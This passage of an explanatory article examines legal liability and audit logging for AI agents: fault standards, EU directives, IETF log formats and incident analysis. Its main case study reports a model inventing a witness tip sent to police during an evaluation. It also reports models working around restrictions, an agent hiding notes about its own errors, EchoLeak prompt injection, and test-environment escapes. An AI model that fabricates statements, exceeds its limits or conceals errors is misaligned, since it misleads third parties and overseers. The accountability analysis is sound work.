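| Recklessness | Knew of a serious and unjustified risk and ignored it | A note, read by the owner, that the agent has deleted backups before |
| Negligence | Should have known of such a risk | The same note, sent to the owner but never opened |

A person claiming compensation usually has to prove only negligence, which a court judges by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done. Some claims don't require the defendant to be at fault. For example, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, and a manufacturer for injuries caused by a defective product.

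The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends the second rule to software, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A company that never kept a log has no log to disclose, but a court can also presume a defect if one is likely and proving it is too technically complex. The directive would not help the shop, because it protects individuals and does not cover damage to data used for professional purposes.

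### Why the law looks behind the agent

The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, and an agent owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, so the tribunal did not need to ask whether the chatbot meant to mislead anyone.

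Even when a case depends on knowledge, a court may look at what a person knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange had reversed the trades, arguing that the seller knew the buyers were making a mistake. The majority examined what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found that he had no such knowledge. It relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always did exactly what he had written. The developer of a language model doesn't choose an agent's individual acts in this way, so what people learned while the agent was running matters more.

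O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers be required to design agents that obey the law. Courts would then need a way to attribute intent to an agent when an offence requires it, and counterfactual reruns might become evidence.

### What a memory log can prove about a person

Suppose the shop had kept a better log, with a column for the caller and the full text of each item. It might include these three entries:

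```
A  02 Mar 09:21  store  by=agent        key=backup-warning
   "February snapshots are the only copy of the old orders."
B  03 Mar 08:40  get    by=owner-login  key=backup-warning   returned in full
C  05 Mar 17:12  store  by=owner-login  key=disk-policy
   "When the disk is nearly full, delete the oldest backups."
```

Entry B shows that the owner's account received the warning two days before the same account wrote the instruction in entry C. That would be good evidence of the owner's recklessness, whatever the agent's purpose in deleting the snapshots. Without entry B, the log would show only that a warning existed somewhere the owner could have looked, which might still support a claim of negligence.

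The owner could answer that an employee used the login, or that the page was open but unread. An investigator could check the first answer against other records, such as the building's door log. If the owner gave the instruction in a chat and the agent stored its own version, the log would list the agent as the author, and the investigator would need the transcript to see what the owner wrote. The zeroclaw trail could not support either side because it doesn't record callers or content.

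### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

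These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that delay them. Under the amendments, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

None of the three articles mentions agent memory. If a hiring agent stored a note to reject applicants from one university and followed it for months, the note would create the kind of risk that Article 12 is meant to expose, so there is a good argument that the log should cover it. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to include the note's text. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the times of use and the database searched.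 The shop's agent is not high-risk, so the articles would not apply to it.

### Two drafts for a common format

Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Two such drafts propose ways to record what agents do. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a file format, and *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a wider system.

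| | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the records | The agent, which may sign them with its own key | The user's side, the agent and outside services each record their part, and a separate service collects the records |
| Contents | Eleven mandatory fields, including time, agent, software version, session, action, outcome and a hash of the previous record | Four types of record: conversations, actions, delegation to other agents, and changes in permission |
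| Intent | No field for it, but a decision record may include a hash of the agent's reasoning | The user's intent, as shown by prompts and approvals |
| Memory operations | No category | No category |
| Standing | First version of an individual draft, aimed at becoming a standard, with an expiry date of 29 September 2026 | First version of an individual draft, intended only as information, with an expiry date of 19 November 2026 |

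Neither document is an IETF standard, and an IETF draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act but wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records. In the draft's example, a payment agent approves a £500 transfer, and the record contains a confidence of 0.97, a count of two alternatives considered, and a hash of the reasoning. If the operator has kept the reasoning elsewhere, an investigator can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. If not, the investigator can't recover the reasoning from the hash. An operator could therefore follow the format exactly and keep nothing that shows what the agent had read.

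The format would record memory operations only indirectly. If the agent fetched a note with a tool, it would record a tool call with hashed parameters. But OpenClaw loads some notes into the context automatically, and neither that step nor compaction fits any of Sharif's seven types of action.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that an auditor compare the agent's recorded behaviour with what the user asked for and what the agent had permission to do at the time. That is often the right comparison for deciding who should pay. The auditor does not have to trust the agent, because outside services record its requests as they receive them. They note that an agent's own records can be useful but cannot by themselves prove anything to a third party. Sharif's format has this weakness, because a signature shows which key signed an entry but not whether the entry is true. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design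 fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude, and it does not cover the model's alignment.

### What researchers want operators to keep

The hashes in these drafts would not be enough to meet the recommendations of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's reasoning. It also recommends keeping the exact model version, its randomness settings, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. A published report could contain redacted logs, while investigators could request the full ones.

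Their list does not name agent memory as a category, though it would cover any memory text that reached the model. It includes a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve with each request to a tool. This description is the developer's interpretation, and an investigator should keep it separate from the record of the request.

Ezell and colleagues use this information to sort causes into three groups: faults in the system, such as in its training; conditions around it, such as a planted instruction; and what they call cognitive errors. In a cognitive error, the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly. They define these errors as observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

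Researchers have used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data, to illustrate the need for better records. From the public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an auditor who has to reach a verdict must be able to recover what the agent did, reconstruct the context, check the act against a rule, trace the chain of responsibility, and trust the evidence. These five dimensions do not include intent. Responsibility here means which user, agent, tool or service produced the result, which is narrower than legal fault.

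Checking an agent's log against a rule can produce one of three verdicts, "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Suppose a rule says that an agent may email customers only with a manager's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, no number of logged emails will show whether the agent followed the rule. Operators should therefore write down their rules before choosing what to log.

### The false police tip

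On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour the company found. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

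Bot Mutiny reported on 11 October that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website had no description of the killer. The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms.

The tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

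Ezell and colleagues' framework suggests several causes to investigate. The test gave a model access to live websites, and the instructions left a gap. The model may also have misunderstood what the form was for, or understood and used it anyway. An investigator would look for the difference in its reasoning, together with the text of the page and the tools it could use. The five dimensions give a similar picture:

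| What the auditor asks | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The tip itself | Clear |
| In what context? | The task, the instructions and the steps before the submission | Requires the transcript |
| Did the act break a rule? | The ban on submitting anything destructive | Depends on what counts as destructive |
| Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the test's designers through the model to the form | Traceable through Anthropic's records |
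| Can the evidence be trusted? | Anthropic's logs and the police's own records | Strong on the fact of submission |

A ban on submitting any form would have made the third answer simple. It would also have been easy for software to enforce.

The grades of fault apply differently to the model and the company. Pennsylvania's law on false reports covers a person who pretends to give the police information about an offence while knowing they have none. A human who had typed the model's words would probably fit that description. But there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so the model's words cannot show that a person had the knowledge the offence requires. A negligence claim would depend on whether a careful company would have let a model submit forms on random live websites, and on what harm resulted. It would not require a finding on whether Haiku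 meant to deceive the police.

The logs are also evidence of what Anthropic knew and when. The company knew about the tip from 28 September, so it could be asked to explain why it took nine days to tell the police. For the 72 days before 28 September, the question is whether it should have searched sooner.

### Privacy and deletion

Keeping everything that Ezell and colleagues recommend slows an agent slightly and, more seriously, puts privacy at risk. In one system that Nian and colleagues describe, checking each tool call and writing a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. A full memory log is a second copy of whatever users have told the agent, including facts about other people. Even without the content, an identifier that links records can reveal which services a person uses. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a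 different identifier for each service where nobody needs to link records across services.

EU data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. It makes exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so an erasure request need not destroy evidence in a dispute. When no exception applies, the operator has to remove the entry even though the log is built to prevent removals. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry with a tombstone, a record containing the original's hash and the reason for deletion.

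In the hospital's toy hash chain, the entries for patients 214, 530 and 388 had the codes 214, 028 and 584. If the hospital erases 530 but keeps 028, an auditor can still check the last entry (7 × 28 + 388 = 584), but not whether the stated reason for the deletion was genuine. An operator could remove an embarrassing entry and cite a privacy request, and the chain would still pass. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare the tombstones with the requests people had actually made.

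The code can also reveal what the hospital erased. Anyone who tries all thousand possible patient numbers will find that only 530 turns 214 into 028. A stronger hash function does not prevent this when there are so few possibilities to try. The hospital can prevent it by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, storing that number separately, and destroying it along with the entry.

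Short retention periods protect privacy but can end before anyone discovers an incident. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If a 30-day limit had applied to its internal tests, the record of the police tip would have disappeared six weeks before the company found it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that operators can extend after an incident, and longer periods for agents that handle money or other people's accounts.

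Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the model's provider does not store their data unless the law requires it. This may make a full investigation impossible, and Ezell and colleagues suggest strictly limiting who can have such a contract. The deployer can still keep its own log. For example, Anthropic's memory tool uses storage that the developer controls, so memory operations pass through the developer's software regardless of what the provider retains.

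### When the agent's purpose still matters

Anthropic could notify the police and suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations without knowing why Haiku had invented a witness, but it needs to know more to prevent something similar elsewhere. Fortune reported that the company attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and that it is changing Claude's training. The tip fits this label poorly, because the reported instructions did not bar the model from using the form and the model had made up the task itself.

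If Haiku treated the form as one more exercise, running such tests on copies of websites may solve the problem. If it invents testimony whenever a form requires some, it could do the same in customers' products, where filling in forms may be the agent's job, and retraining would be more appropriate. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by rerunning the test on copied pages, with a restaurant survey in place of the police form or an added line saying that detectives read every answer.

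Some safeguards work regardless of the agent's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But it might not have stopped the police tip, because that agent was supposed to have internet access. Such a safeguard covers the acts its designers anticipated, while changing the tendency behind an act might also prevent other acts.

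Purpose also affects how widely a developer expects the behaviour to recur. In September, Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to repeat their attacks on outside systems in ordinary use, partly because the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they were given. If the evidence had suggested that the models wanted to break into companies for some other reason, restricting cybersecurity tests would not have been enough.

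A finding about an agent's purpose can later become evidence against a person. Suppose reruns show that the shop's agent deletes its notes about errors it could not repair, and the owner reads the results but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. If the agent hides another error and the shop loses more orders, a claimant can use those results to show that the owner knew of the risk, which strengthens the argument for recklessness rather than negligence.

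This gives companies a reason not to investigate. Courts can weaken that reason by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as some already do in criminal cases. Legislators can weaken it by requiring companies to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU already requires such reports for AI that poses systemic risk, but that developers otherwise have little incentive to share some of what they find. Inquiries that do not assign blame, like those in aviation, would also give companies less reason to fear investigating.
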